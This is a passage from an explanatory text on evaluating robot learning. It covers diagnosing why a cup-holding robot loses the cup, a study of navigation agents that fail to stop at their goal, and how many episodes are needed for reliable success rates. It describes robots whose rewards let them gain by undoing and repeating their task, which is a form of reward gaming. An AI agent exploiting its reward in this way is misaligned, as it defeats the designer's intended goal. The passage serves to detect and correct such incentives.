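| Offsetting | 30 | 1.0 | 9% | 0.9 | 0 |

The cycling robot can be identified by its number of losses. The other three lose the cup equally often but differ in their returns. The clumsy robot earns less when it loses the cup, so its reward is right and it needs more training or a better gripper. The indifferent robot earns the same either way, so its reward should be changed to favor keeping the cup up. The offsetting robot earns more by removing the cup. Its task reward is 1 in both cases in the separate logs, so the difference comes from the penalty.

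In practice, a robot may be clumsy and also have an incentive to cycle, and a high return doesn't prove that the incentive caused the behavior. The loop check on a reward machine can show in advance which cycles yield a net reward. The designer can then retrain the robot without the suspected reward or penalty and see whether it still loses what it achieved.

Changing what the agent knows can also show why it fails. *StopWatch* (2026) studies agents that must find an object and then stop to declare that they have arrived. One agent came within 0.25 meters of the object in 76 percent of episodes but succeeded in only 52 percent, because it often walked past without stopping. When the researchers told the same agent whether the object was in view and how far away it was, success rose to 89 percent. The agent could stop but hadn't recognized that it had arrived. Designers who plan to stop a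 real robot at its first success also need a reliable way to detect that success.

### How many episodes to run

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) criticizes papers that report a success rate with little information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. It recommends adding other metrics, a statistical analysis and a description of the failures.

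The number of episodes matters especially for rare losses. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* uses the Wilson interval, which measures the uncertainty in a success rate and works well even when the rate is near zero. With 60 successes in 100 episodes, the 95 percent interval runs from about 50 to 69 percent. If the cup robot never loses the cup in 100 episodes, the interval for its true loss rate still extends to 3.7 percent. Ruling out a loss rate of 1 percent takes about 380 episodes without a loss.
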